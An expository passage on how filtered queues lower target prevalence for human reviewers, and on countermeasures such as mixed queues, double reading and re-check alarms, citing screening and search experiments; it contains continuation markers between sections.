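The base rate alone can mislead a reviewer, because she should adjust to it only to the extent that the filter used evidence she doesn't have. A more informative figure would be how often cases that reviewers had rated about as suspicious as the one she is reviewing turned out to be targets. The organisation would have to update this figure whenever it retrained the filter.

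A reviewer who alternated between a queue with targets in 3.2% of cases and one with targets in 0.6% would see targets in 1.9% of cases overall. This could make her less likely to stop searching too early in the second queue, without adding cases to it. But she should use a different threshold for each queue, and she may forget which one applies to each case.

The added targets also have to be related to the rare ones. Chen and Howe report that in the 2007 experiments, people found a rare tool more often when another tool was common. A water bottle that appeared in 44% of displays did not help people find a gun that appeared in 1%. Mixing spam into a queue of violent threats would therefore raise the number of violations without necessarily helping moderators notice the threats. There is also little for mixing to correct if a filter has left prevalence unchanged.

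A second reader can catch targets that the first one missed, whatever the prevalence. Experiments have had mixed results on whether this reduces the low-prevalence effect. Kunar and colleagues count the 2007 results as a success for double reading, while Chen and Howe count them as a failure because when one searcher missed a target, the other tended to miss it too.

Two readers missing the same case is a particular worry in a filtered queue, because both see the same hard cases in the same altered mix. The Córdoba trial can't show how much a second reader adds, because neither of its strategies used a single reader. Giving the second reader a mix with more easy cases might make the two readers' errors less alike.

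An option that takes less work is an alarm like the one in the German screening study, which prompts a reviewer to look again after clearing a case that the software rated highly suspicious. The alarm can't help with targets that the software gives intermediate scores, which make up most of what remains after the software has handled the clear positives and clear negatives.
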